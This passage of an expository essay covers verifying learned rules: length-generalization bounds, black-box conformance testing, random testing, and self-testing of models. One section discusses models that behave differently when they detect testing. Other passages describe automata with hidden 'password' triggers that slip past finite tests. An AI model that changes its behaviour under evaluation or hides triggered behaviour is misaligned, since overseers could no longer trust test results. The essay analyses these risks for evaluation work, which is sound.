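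To use it, the observer has to know N(F<sub>c</sub>) or some number at least as large. N(F<sub>c</sub>) always exists because F<sub>c</sub> is finite, but there may be no way to calculate it. Chen and colleagues show that a program can compute an upper bound for every c exactly when equivalence is decidable for that kind of rule, meaning that a program can determine, for any two of the rules, whether they give the same answer to every string.

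Suppose first that we can compute a bound. Then we can decide whether two rules are equivalent. We let c be the size of the larger rule, compute the bound for c, and run both rules on every string up to that length. The rules are equivalent if and only if they agree on all of those strings.

Now suppose that we can decide whether any two rules are equivalent. We can then find N(F<sub>c</sub>) by listing all the rules of size at most c and comparing every pair. For each pair that is not equivalent, we try longer and longer strings until the two rules disagree, which they eventually must. The longest string needed for any pair gives N(F<sub>c</sub>) exactly. There are finitely many pairs, so the procedure ends, although it may take far too long to be practical.

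When equivalence is decidable, a learner that knows a limit on the target's size can identify the target finitely instead of in the limit. It computes a length large enough that any two inequivalent rules within the size limit disagree on some string up to that length. It makes no guess until it has seen all the strings up to that length, and then outputs the only rule within the size limit that fits.

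### Parity with a limited number of states

Finite automata are the easiest case. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and each symbol determines how it moves between a fixed number of states. Each state is labeled "member" or "non-member", and the automaton's answer is the label of the state it ends in. Parity needs two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. A 1 moves the automaton to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is.

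Chen and colleagues show that for automata with at most c states, strings of length up to 2c − 2 are enough to tell any two apart if they ever give different answers. The proof is standard. We put two automata side by side, for at most 2c states in total, and group the states by the answers they lead to. Before any symbols are read, there are at most two groups, "member" and "non-member". Each time we allow one more symbol, either some group splits or the grouping stays the same, and once it stays the same it never changes again. Starting from two groups, at most 2c − 2 splits can happen before every state is alone, so if the two starting states ever end up in different groups, some string of at most 2c − 2 symbols separates them.

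With at most two states, this length is 2, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 strings to check. We can see directly why strings of one symbol would not be enough. In parity the empty string is a member, "0" is a member and "1" is not. These three answers determine everything about a two-state automaton except where it goes from the "non-member" state, and that leaves four possibilities:

| From "non-member", reading 0 | From "non-member", reading 1 | Rule | Answer to 10 | Answer to 11 |
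|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays | moves to "member" | parity | no | yes |
| stays | stays | contains no 1 | no | no |
| moves to "member" | stays | does not end in 1 | yes | no |
| moves to "member" | moves to "member" | every 1 that leaves "member" is followed by another symbol | yes | yes |

The strings 10 and 11 distinguish all four. So if the observer knows the model has at most two states, correct answers on the seven strings prove that it computes parity for strings of every length.

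For automata with at most five states, the formula gives length 8, and there are 2<sup>9</sup> − 1 = 511 strings of that length or shorter. One rival with five states counts the 1s up to four and then stops. It accepts strings with no 1s, two 1s, or four or more. It agrees with parity on every string of up to four symbols and makes its first mistake on 11111.

The figure of 511 covers any target with up to five states. If the target is parity, the sorting argument involves only 2 + 5 = 7 states, so the 63 strings of length 5 or less are enough. The rival shows that stopping at length 4 would not be enough.

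### Rules for which nobody can compute a bound

Context-free grammars generate strings by repeatedly replacing symbols. They are more powerful than finite automata because they can also describe brackets nested to any depth. A computer can quickly check whether a grammar generates a particular string, but no program can decide for every pair of grammars whether they generate the same strings. This is true even for linear grammars, where each replacement contains at most one symbol that can itself be replaced.

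The theorem shows that grammars have no computable length bound. Gold's learner still finds the right grammar eventually, but for any proposed formula for when to stop, some two grammars agree on every string up to the length it gives and disagree on a longer one. The grid-based machines of Papazov and colleagues present the same kind of obstacle, because provably no algorithm can supply a sufficient test length for them.

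For transformers, the corresponding theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language for rules about strings. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that satisfy a condition, add and subtract these counts, compare the result with a constant, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". It can check that a string has more a's than b's with one comparison of counts. Checking that brackets balance and never nest more than four deep takes two levels of counting, because the program has to check the difference between opening and closing brackets at every position.

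Chen and colleagues found bounds on how long the examples need to be for some simple C-RASP programs. For one-layer programs that compare the number of 1s with the length of the string, a length proportional to T² is enough, where T is the largest number allowed in the program. They also found a bound for a restricted kind of two-layer program, but the general case remained open.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that there is no computable bound for C-RASP in general, even with two layers. The result also applies to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, the step that combines information from different positions. Earlier work had shown that these transformers recognise exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs, and that the translation preserves the number of layers.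 The 2026 result does not conflict with the two-layer bound of Chen and colleagues, whose restricted programs leave out some constants and cannot check even the brackets in the example above.

#### From equations to strings

The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich finished proving that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Diophantine equation has a solution. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and no strings otherwise.

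1. Break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z, adding new variables where necessary.
2. Represent the value of each variable by the number of times its letter occurs in a string. A program can then check x + y = z by counting letters.
3. For multiplication, require the string to have a special shape. The string for 2 × 3 = 6 is xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY (without the spaces). It has two x's, three y's and six z's, and the capital letters are only markers.
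4. Join the strings for all the small equations with separators, and check that each variable occurs the same number of times in every part where it is used.

The program needs the capital letters because C-RASP counts from the beginning of the string and cannot restart the count at each block. At every y, the program checks that the number of z's minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that the numbers of z's and Z's are equal. These checks force every block to contain as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the product.

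If a program could decide whether any two C-RASP programs are equivalent, it could compare the constructed program with one that rejects every input, and so decide whether the equation has a solution. No program can do this for every equation, so equivalence of C-RASP programs is undecidable. Chen and colleagues' theorem therefore rules out a computable length bound.

Suppose the target rule is to reject every string, and the model is a two-layer transformer built from an equation that nobody knows how to solve or prove unsolvable. The model may reject every string that anyone tries. Whether it is right on its whole domain depends on whether the equation has a solution, and an observer may not know this even after reading all the weights and understanding exactly what they do. Access to the weights still helps with many models of this kind, since we can prove that many equations have no solution,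 but no procedure works for every such model.

### Fixed precision and other idealisations

Real transformers differ from these because their hardware stores numbers with a fixed number of bits, while attention needs more digits to count the positions in longer strings. Yang and colleagues therefore also study transformers that round inside attention. These can count only up to some limit, and they do have a computable bound on the length needed. That length grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, which depends on its precision, its number of layers and the width of its internal activity.

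They also show that, in the worst case, test strings must be exponentially long in the number of bits of precision. With p bits, a one-layer transformer can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2<sup>p</sup> a's. For p = 16, no string with fewer than 65,536 a's distinguishes it from a model that rejects every string. A general guarantee that covers such models must therefore include a test string at least that long, so certification at fixed precision is possible in principle but usually not in practice.

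The theory assumes an ideal learner with every string up to the required length, correct labels and unlimited computing power. Even for finite automata, finding the smallest one that fits the data is computationally hard, and nobody has shown that ordinary training finds it. Yang and colleagues argue that if learning is difficult under these ideal conditions, it should be harder in practice, and they suggest that this is one reason transformers trained on short strings eventually fail on long ones. They mention experiments in which transformers trained on lengths up to 40 handled lengths up to 500 but did worse on longer strings.

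I think this explanation is possible, but the theorem does not establish it. The theorem concerns the hardest pairs of rules of a given size, and a task like addition may not be among them. A network could also fail because its training method leads it to another rule, even when the data contain enough information to identify the right one. The idealisations matter less for an observer, because comparing a finished model with its target requires no assumptions about training.

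Follow-up work has reduced the number of strings needed. If strings can be up to 2<sup>n</sup> long, there are about 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> of them, which is doubly exponential in n. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that strings with a short compressed description, such as "a repeated a million times, then b", are enough. Their result covers fixed-precision transformers and one-layer C-RASP programs, and reduces the number of examples from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the rule. The longest strings are no shorter, however, and may still be too long to feed to a real model.

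Zetzsche and colleagues use this to explain a puzzle about parity. In repeated experiments, transformers have not learned parity in a way that extends to longer strings. According to a leading hypothesis, transformers generalise to longer strings exactly when some C-RASP program can express the rule. C-RASP can express parity restricted to strings with at most k a's, for any fixed k, but transformers fail to learn this restricted version too, even for k = 50. The new bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with k for restricted parity, but only polynomially for the rule "more than k a's", which transformers learned much better in their experiments. The exponential bound is consistent with the failure at k = 50, but because it is an upper bound, it does not prove that so many examples are necessary.

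*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) gives an explicit length C for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings (extra inputs that mark where each symbol stands). If two such transformers give the same outputs on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings. The proof follows both transformers with a single automaton that detects any disagreement. This automaton never returns to a state it has left, because a transformer adds to its record of earlier symbols and never removes anything. It can therefore change state only a limited number of times. If some long string causes a disagreement, we can delete every symbol that did not change the state, and the short string that remains causes the same disagreement.

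For a two-letter alphabet and fixed precision, C grows at most with the square of the number of layers. For a language model, C can be far larger. One of the two formulas for C contains the number of representable values raised to a power that depends on the width of each attention head. With 16-bit numbers and a width of 64, that factor alone can exceed 10<sup>300</sup>. The other formula grows very quickly with vocabulary size.

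The guarantee also requires that a transformer of this kind can express the target. None can express parity, because an automaton for parity has to keep returning to its two states. So an observer who knows a model has this design can conclude, without testing it, that it has not learned parity for strings of every length.

Henry and colleagues also prove approximate guarantees for random strings, which show that a few long examples can be more useful than many short ones. If the examples are shorter than C, their theorem guarantees nothing about longer strings, however many examples there are. If they are exactly length C, it requires s<sup>C</sup> times as many random examples as it would with much longer strings, where s is the number of letters in the alphabet.

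### A finite test for a black box

Engineers who test software and hardware have a version of this certificate that directly uses the known target. The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed independently, takes a finite automaton as the specification and produces a finite list of tests. If the black box under test is also a finite automaton, has at most e more states than the specification, and passes every test, it agrees with the specification on all of the infinitely many possible inputs. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) point out in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* that no finite list could do this for black boxes of unlimited size.

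Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, explain how to build the tests. Each one has three parts:

- a string that takes the specification to one of its states, with at least one such string for every state that it can reach;
- any sequence of up to e + 1 symbols;
- a string from a set that distinguishes every pair of different states in the specification.

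The test list contains every combination of these parts. If the specification has no redundant states and the black box passes the tests, strings that lead to different states of the specification must also lead to different states of the black box. These strings therefore reach as many states of the black box as the specification has, leaving at most e others. Any of those others that the black box can reach must be within e more steps. One more symbol then tests every move out of every state, and the final part checks that the black box has arrived in a state that matches the specification.

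*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (Larrauri and Bloem, 2022) gives the number of tests for a specification with n states and k input symbols as of the order of n² × k<sup>e+1</sup>. For parity, n and k are both 2. The next table compares this estimate with the number of tests parity needs under the W-method and with the minimum for any method.

| Extra states (e) | Estimate, n² × k<sup>e+1</sup> | W-method tests for parity, 3 × 2<sup>e+1</sup> − 1 | Minimum for any method, 2<sup>e</sup> |
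|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 8,192 | 6,143 | 1,024 |
| 40 | about 9 trillion | about 6.6 trillion | about 1.1 trillion |

With no extra states, the five tests are the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11, the same ones that separated the four automata earlier. At a million tests a second, testing for 40 extra states would take about 76 days, and testing for 60 would take more than 200,000 years.

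Better test design cannot avoid this growth, because an automaton can use extra states to recognize a password. For any string of e symbols, an automaton with only e extra states can answer parity correctly except when the input begins with that string, its password, and then give the opposite answer. There are 2<sup>e</sup> possible passwords, and each test can begin with only one, so an observer needs at least 2<sup>e</sup> tests to exclude all these automata. Larrauri and Bloem therefore describe the W-method as optimal in the worst case, although later methods often need fewer tests in practice.

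Observers can reduce the number of tests by assuming more about the black box. Kruger and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine with four inputs: coffee, espresso, tea and a one-euro coin. The example specification does not use the tea and espresso buttons. Allowing for two extra states, the W-method produces 112 tests. If the observer assumes that neither button is needed to reach a hidden state, only 12 tests remain. But Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot check such an assumption. Any failed test proves the machine wrong, but passing all 12 proves it right only if the assumption is true.

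The limit on the number of states is an assumption of the same kind, and it is hard to justify for neural networks. A recurrent network, which carries its memory from one symbol to the next, can have 2<sup>80</sup> states, or about 10<sup>24</sup>, with a memory of only ten eight-bit units. The W-method would need an impossible number of tests to allow for all of them. If the network used only a few of these states, as the networks of Papazov and colleagues appeared to, a small list of tests would be enough. But the observer would have to prove that it never uses the others, and the network's answers to the tests cannot show that.

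## What random testing can guarantee

An observer who can accept a few errors needs far fewer tests than the W-method requires, and doesn't have to assume a limit on the model's number of states. The observer draws cases at random, compares the model's answers with the right ones, and gets an upper bound on the fraction of cases the model gets wrong.

Suppose the model is wrong on a fraction ε of the domain, and the observer draws every case with equal probability. One test misses the errors with probability 1 − ε. If the draws are independent, m tests all miss them with probability

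(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> ≤ e<sup>−εm</sup>.

A model with error rate ε passes m independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is less than d whenever ε is greater than ln(1/d)/m. So if a model passes m tests without an error, we can conclude with confidence 1 − d that its error rate is at most ln(1/d)/m.

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is about 3, so passing all 3,000 tests gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the model's error rate. The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the model would pass all 3,000 tests in fewer than 5% of such runs. The probability that this particular model's error rate is within the bound also depends on how plausible that was before the tests.

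The formula doesn't depend on the size of the domain or on the model, so the same 3,000 tests give the same 0.1% bound for a tiny network and a huge one. But 0.1% of a large domain is a lot of cases. There are 10<sup>20</sup> ordered pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, so a model that passes could still get about 10<sup>17</sup> sums wrong.

Those errors may also follow a pattern. An adder that fails on the long carries described earlier gets only about one random sum in 2,200 wrong, so it has about a one-in-four chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

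Reducing the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests. To reduce it to one wrong sum in 10<sup>20</sup>, the observer would need 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> random tests, which is three times the number of pairs. Random testing is therefore useful for showing that errors are rare, but if the claim is that there are none, testing every pair would take fewer tests.

The observer must also choose the model before drawing the tests. If a developer trains 20 models that are all slightly worse than the bound allows, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing d by 20 corrects for this and only doubles the number of tests, to about 6,000 per model. Adjusting a model until it passes the same 3,000 tests is harder to correct for, because those tests are no longer independent of the model.

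### Tests that leave out the cases that matter

The bound applies only to cases drawn the same way as the tests, and the cases that arise in use may be distributed differently. If the observer draws numbers of up to ten digits with equal probability, 90% have ten digits, and only one pair in 10<sup>16</sup> has both numbers below 100. A model that got all of these small sums wrong would almost certainly pass, although they are the ones people are most likely to ask for.

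In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called a related problem in training "underspecification". They trained the same design several times, changing only details such as the random starting point, and got models that did equally well on held-out data but differed on other kinds of cases.

This suggests training several models and testing wherever they disagree. Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, show why agreement is not enough. They study predictions about materials when two chemical elements have been measured separately but never together. Similarly, x + y and x + y + xy give the same answer whenever x or y is zero, so no number of sums containing a zero can distinguish them. If several models all learn the wrong formula, they will agree with each other on every untested sum.

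In their experiments on real materials, disagreement between models was a poor guide to which pairs of elements were hard to predict. Twenty measurements of the elements together were enough to rank the pairs by difficulty, but not to predict reliably how large the errors would be. They also show that if the unseen effect is a mixture of a few known forms, a few well-chosen measurements can estimate it. In the example with sums, if the only possible error is some multiple of xy, asking for 1 + 1 reveals it. But the observer has to know what forms the error can take, and cannot learn this from the tests that missed it.

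Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, describe a way to check a set of tests before using it on any model. The observer lists the ways a model might behave and looks for two behaviours that differ in the property of interest but give the same responses to every test. If such a pair exists, repeating the tests cannot tell the two apart. For simple logic questions, they listed seven behaviours. Only one, updating the answer exactly when the facts called for it, was correct. Asking only the original questions could not distinguish any of the seven. Their full design, with 36 kinds of observation, distinguished all seven, and some designs with only two kinds separated the correct behaviour from the other six.

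They then tested two small language models. The models answered 62.0% of the original questions correctly, but they also changed the answer when an edit required it and kept it when an edit did not in only 32.4% of cases. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the second score requires several answers to be right at once. The two kinds of edit also looked different, so a model could have reacted to the wording instead of the logic. The method covers only behaviours that someone has thought to list.

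### Models that behave differently under test

Sampling also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that finite behavioural tests cannot establish how a model behaves in general when two conditions hold. The first is that the model can react to signs of testing. The second is that another possible model would give the same responses in the tests but behave differently elsewhere. The theorem assumes that such alternatives are possible and does not show that training produces them.

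Santos-Grueiro also limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use, based on how much its input reveals about whether it is being tested. In a simple version, the best possible guesser sees one input, equally likely to come from a test or from real use, and guesses its source correctly with probability p. The model's error rates in the two settings can then differ by at most 2p − 1. If nothing distinguishes the inputs, p is one half and the error rates are equal. But even at p = 0.51, the error rate could be 2 percentage points higher in real use, which is 20 times the 0.1% that 3,000 error-free tests allow.

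An observer can reduce this risk by drawing test cases from real requests and presenting them in exactly the same way. This is easy for single sums but harder for long tasks, because each step gives the model more information about its surroundings.

### Checking multiplication with additions

Comparing a model's answers with the right ones requires a source of right answers. If that source is another program, it may contain the same mistake as the model. For some concepts, the observer can instead check the model's answers against each other.

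Suppose a model is said to compute 37x modulo 101, which is the remainder after dividing 37x by 101. Its inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and f(x) is its answer to x. If the model is right, then for all x and y

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y),

where both additions are modulo 101. The observer asks for f(5), f(9) and f(14), and the model answers 84, 30 and 13. Since 84 + 30 = 114, which is 13 modulo 101, the answers are consistent. The observer has checked this with additions alone, and without knowing any of the right answers.

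The observer could easily check all 101 inputs, but the same test works when the modulus has hundreds of digits. Computer scientists usually call it the BLR test, after Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. It is the basis of self-testing, which *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) introduced for programs that may contain errors. The test needs only query access, so it applies to a trained model too.

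If the equation held for every pair, f(x) would be the sum of x copies of f(1), so f would be multiplication by a constant. Random checks can only show that the equation holds for most pairs. This is not obviously enough, since f might satisfy the equation for most pairs without being close to any function that satisfies it for all of them.

Ben Or, Coppersmith and colleagues (2004), in *Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing, and Distributions Close to their Self-Convolutions*, prove that this cannot happen if the checks fail rarely enough. Let ρ be the probability that a random check fails, and let δ be the smallest fraction of answers that would have to change to make f exactly additive. If ρ is below 2/9, then δ is at most the smaller solution t of

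3t − 6t² = ρ.

That solution is at most ρ/2, and close to ρ/3 when ρ is small. The theorem covers functions between any two finite groups, which are sets with an operation that behaves in some basic ways like addition. The whole numbers modulo 101 are one example.

After 3,000 clean checks, the sampling bound gives ρ ≤ 0.1% with 95% confidence, so f differs from multiplication by some constant on at most about 0.033% of inputs. Each check uses three answers, for a total of 9,000. Comparing 9,000 answers with the right ones would give the same 0.033% bound, so this kind of check does not reduce the number of queries, but it can be done without knowing the right answers. *Stability of approximate group actions* (2020) also notes that the number of checks does not depend on the size of the groups.

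#### Why passing most checks is enough

*Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) gives a short proof with slightly weaker constants, for ρ below 1/6. For any r, f(x + r) − f(r) estimates what f(x) should be, based on the function's other answers. Let g(x) be the most common estimate over all r.

1. The function g is close to f. If f(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the estimates at x disagree with f(x), and each disagreement is a failed check. So there can be such a difference on at most a fraction 2ρ of inputs.
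2. The estimates at every x mostly agree. The estimates from r and s are equal if f(r) + f(s − r) = f(s) and f(x + r) + f(s − r) = f(x + s). For random r and s, each of these is a random check and fails with probability ρ. Two estimates therefore agree with probability at least 1 − 2ρ, so the most common estimate must make up at least that share.
3. The function g is exactly additive. For any x and y, and a random r, each of the equations g(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), g(y) = f(r) − f(r − y) and g(x + y) = f(x + r) − f(r − y) fails with probability at most 2ρ. Since 6ρ is less than 1, some r satisfies all three. Adding the first two gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y).

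Ben Or and colleagues show that the threshold of 2/9 in the stronger theorem cannot be raised. Their example is a function that divides by three and rounds to the nearest whole number, working modulo a power of three. A check fails only when both numbers round down or both round up, which happens with probability 2/9. Yet every exactly additive function agrees with it on only three inputs, however many inputs there are. A model that passes seven checks out of nine may therefore be far from any multiplication.

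#### Fixing the constant

Additive checks cannot show that the constant is 37, because a model that multiplies by 38 passes them all. Asking for f(1) is risky, since that may be one of the rare errors. Instead, the observer draws a random z and checks that

f(z + 1) = f(z) + 37.

For example, f(9) is 30, so f(10) should be 67. If the model is within δ of multiplication by another constant, it can pass this check only when at least one of its two answers differs from that multiplication, which has probability at most 2δ. When δ is 0.033%, a single check detects the wrong constant more than 99.9% of the time.

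This second check is not enough without the first. A model could compute 37x on the lower half of its inputs and 37x + 1 on the upper half. Half its answers would be wrong, but it would fail the second check only at the two places where the halves meet, so random testing with a large modulus would almost certainly miss the error. The same model would fail about five in eight of the additive checks, because those compare inputs that are far apart.

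*A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives figures for a general version in which both factors vary. For 95% confidence, the test uses about 5,050 additive checks and 140 checks of the second kind. It tolerates some failures, accepting programs that are wrong on at most one input in 864 and rejecting those that are wrong on at least one in 16. Programs in between may be accepted or rejected.

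### From mostly right to right on every input

The estimates in Goldreich's proof also have a practical use. Suppose the model passes the checks but wrongly answers 50 when asked for f(14). An observer can instead choose a random r, say 9, ask for f(23) and f(9), and subtract the second answer from the first. The model answers 43 and 30, which gives the correct value, 43 − 30 = 13.

This works because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input, even though they are related. If the model is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs, each of the two answers is wrong with probability δ, so f(x + r) − f(r) is right with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With δ at 0.033%, the majority of three attempts is wrong less than once in 700,000 times. This bound holds for every x, including inputs the model always gets wrong when given them directly. Rubinfeld and colleagues call this self-correction.

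With self-correction, testers don't need to test the particular cases that matter to users. The model only has to be right on most inputs drawn with equal probability, and self-correction then gives the right answer on any input a user chooses.

Random testing also helps with models that behave differently under test. Each query, whether from a check or a correction, is on its own a random number. If the model answers each query separately and the surrounding text is always the same, it cannot distinguish testing from use. A model that sees several queries together might still do so, because a check involves three numbers and a correction only two.

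Self-correction can also protect against a hidden password of the kind that defeated the W-method. Two strings of 0s and 1s of the same fixed length can be combined by writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. Parity is additive under this operation, and *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states the same 1 − 2δ guarantee for functions of this kind. If a model computes parity correctly except on strings that begin with a particular 40-symbol password, finding the password could take about a trillion tests. But the model is wrong on only one string in 2<sup>40</sup>, so a single corrected answer is wrong with probability at most 2/2<sup>40</sup>, even if the string begins with the password. A short password would make the model wrong on more strings, but random tests would quickly find some of them.

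The guarantee covers the model only when it is used with the correction procedure. The model alone still gives the wrong answer for 14 or for strings that begin with the password, so a user who queries it directly gets no protection. The guarantee also holds only at the confidence level of the tests, so it is not a certificate, and for parity it covers one input length at a time. Proving that a model is right on inputs of every length requires the exact methods of the previous section.

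### Which concepts have enough structure

Self-correction is possible when the answer for any input follows easily from the answers for a few random inputs. Warmbrand lists several concepts with this property, including multiplication, powers modulo a number, and multiplication of matrices and polynomials. To correct a product modulo R, the observer splits each factor into two random parts, asks the model for the four products of those parts, and adds the answers modulo R. If the model is wrong on at most one product in 16, all four answers are right at least three quarters of the time, and the most common result of 36 attempts is right at least 95% of the time.

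Polynomials have a similar structure. If we work modulo a prime number larger than d + 1, then d + 1 other points on a random line through x determine the value at x of a polynomial of degree d. For squares, three points are enough:

x² = 3(x + r)² − 3(x + 2r)² + (x + 3r)².

With x = 5 and r = 10, this gives 675 − 1,875 + 1,225 = 25. Each of the three points is individually random, so the same argument applies, but using more points increases the chance of an error. *Self-correcting polynomial programs* (Noubir and Nussbaumer, 1996) gives a correction method that needs fewer queries than a simple majority vote.

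The observer's work also has to be easier than the task. Addition has the right structure, but an observer who can combine the answers can already add, and so could check the sums directly. Warmbrand requires the tester to run faster than any correct program for the task, so that it cannot simply redo the computation.

Ordinary whole numbers cause another difficulty because there are infinitely many of them, so it is impossible to draw one from them all with equal probability. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) describes how researchers have therefore built tests for linear functions on finite ranges of numbers. These methods could verify a multiplier on eight-digit numbers, but would not show that it can handle nine digits.

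Many concepts have no such structure. We know of no way to combine a photograph of a husky with one of a wolf to get a third photograph whose label follows from theirs. Some weaker relations do hold. For example, a mirror image of a husky still shows a husky. But a network that recognises huskies by the snow in the background also satisfies this relation, because the mirror image of a snowy picture is snowy too. So does a network that labels every picture "wolf". A relation is only useful for self-testing if every function that nearly satisfies it is close to one of a few candidates that the observer can tell apart. *Testing Properties of Functions on Finite Groups* (2015) credits Ronitt Rubinfeld with a sufficient condition for testing an equation of this general kind with a fixed number of queries, but nobody has such an equation for a concept like "husky".

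Even strong structure in a model's answers does not show that the answers come from the concept. A model could multiply x by 38 and subtract x, or multiply x by 64 and take the negative, since 37 and −64 are the same modulo 101. Both procedures give the same answers as multiplying by 37, so they pass every check.

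## Experiments that check the rule behind the answer

Besides asking for answers, an observer with only query access can ask a model to state its rule, write out its steps, or use the rule in a different kind of task. If the model's answers come from the target rule, these other responses should fit that rule too. Several research teams have built experiments on this idea and have often found models that answer well but do much worse at one of the other tasks.

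A model that gives the right answer but states the wrong rule may have reached the answer some other way, or it may follow the right rule and describe it badly. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what somebody does on a particular occasion. A right answer doesn't prove competence, and a wrong one doesn't rule it out, since people who know how to add still make mistakes in long sums.

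### From a word problem to a formula

Barman and colleagues took 214 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and paired each with a new problem that has the same structure but a different story and different numbers. In one original problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, keeps back 53 and 89 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. The formula (a − b − c) × d gives the daily income in both.

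The researchers asked each of ten language models to solve the new problem directly, write a general formula for the old one, and apply that formula to the new numbers. They named the variables and told the model which number each one stood for, so the model only had to find how the quantities were related.

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, two sizes of the same openly available model, scored almost the same when they solved the new problems directly (91.6% and 90.2%). When they wrote their own formulas and used them, the smaller model scored about 15 points lower (72.0%, compared with 86.9%).

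This doesn't show that the smaller model lacked the rule. A child who knows no algebra can solve the egg problem, and others like it, one subtraction at a time. The form of the answer also affects the score. On 190 simple addition and subtraction problems, Qwen3-8B gave the right number for 90.0% and the right formula for 64.7%. Five worked examples in the prompt reduced this gap from 25 points to 15, and with those examples three of the smallest models did better on formulas than on numbers. The test accepted a formula only if it matched the expected one exactly, so part of the gap may come from differences in notation.

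The researchers also made the numbers much larger, with up to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B had written a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It answered 181 of those 191 correctly with the original numbers, but only 90 with the large ones. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy across all problems fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time. These models had the formula but got the arithmetic wrong, which is a failure of execution. They had no calculator, and the researchers had switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning mode.

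One control suggests that the formula did not contribute much to the successes either. With the large numbers, Qwen3-32B got 36.4% right when it solved the problem as written and 43.5% right when it used its formula. It got 45.3% right when the researchers gave it the problem with a list of which number played which role but no formula, so the list was apparently what helped.

### Steps that don't lead to the answer

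A more direct check is to give the model a procedure and inspect every step. Barman and colleagues supplied a rule for adding two numbers column by column. At each step, the model has to add the last digits and any carry, record the new digit and carry, and drop the last digits. For 95 + 17, it adds 5 and 7, records 2, carries 1, and drops the 5 and 7. It then adds 9, 1 and the carry to get 11, so the answer is 112.

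Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct sequence of steps. Across all the lengths tested, it dropped the last digits correctly almost every time, but its carries were right only about half the time, no better than always writing the same carry. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded a 0 at every step, continued after it should have stopped, and finished on a line that stands for 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Of its 594 correct sums, only 28 matched the result of its own steps.

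So most of these correct answers did not come from the written steps. The experiment cannot show where they came from, which is a question for research on the network's internal activity. Yet writing the faulty steps seems to have helped. With 35-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 39% right when it wrote out those steps, 26% when it answered immediately and 14% when it worked step by step in its own way. Copying out the shrinking numbers may have kept the columns aligned, but nobody has tested that explanation.

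Barman and colleagues argue that a model that has learned the rule should get worse gradually as numbers get longer, and that a sudden collapse suggests it has learned something else. If a model has the same small chance of a slip at every digit and gets 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get roughly 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B got 39%, which is not far from that. Llama-3.1-70B got 82% of the five-digit sums right, so by the same calculation it should get about 25% at 35 digits, but it got none of the 100 right.

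A constant rate of slips therefore can't explain Llama's collapse, although Llama may have lost track of the long numbers rather than followed a different rule. The calculation doesn't show that Qwen followed the right rule either. Qwen's scores fell roughly as they would for a careful adder who makes occasional mistakes, but its written steps show that it wasn't following the procedure it had been given.

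The same method can also produce positive evidence. In a set of 500 yes-or-no questions about geometry, each prompt stated the rule, such as a test for whether three points lie on a line, and the researchers checked the working behind every correct answer. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0% of the questions correctly, and 61.6% correctly with sound working. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, but only 17.6% correctly with sound working. Guessing would score about 50%, so the answers alone would hardly distinguish the two models. However, Qwen3-32B's results in geometry do not carry over to addition, where it does not follow the rules it receives.

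### Grading the rules that models state

These experiments gave the models the rule or most of its parts, but the grid puzzles in François Chollet's 2019 Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) require the solver to find the rule from a few examples. ConceptARC, the simpler set described earlier, is organised around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Beger and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both a rule and an output grid. They judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples without capturing that idea, or failed to fit them.

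The following table combines their percentages to show how often grids and rules matched, as a share of all 480 test grids. "Another rule" includes rules that don't fit the examples. All the models could run Python code.

| Model and form of the puzzle | Right grid, intended rule | Right grid, another rule | Wrong grid, intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 55% | 21% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 44% | 10% | 13% |
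| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 44% | 17% | 2% |
| o3, images | 20% | 9% | 20% |
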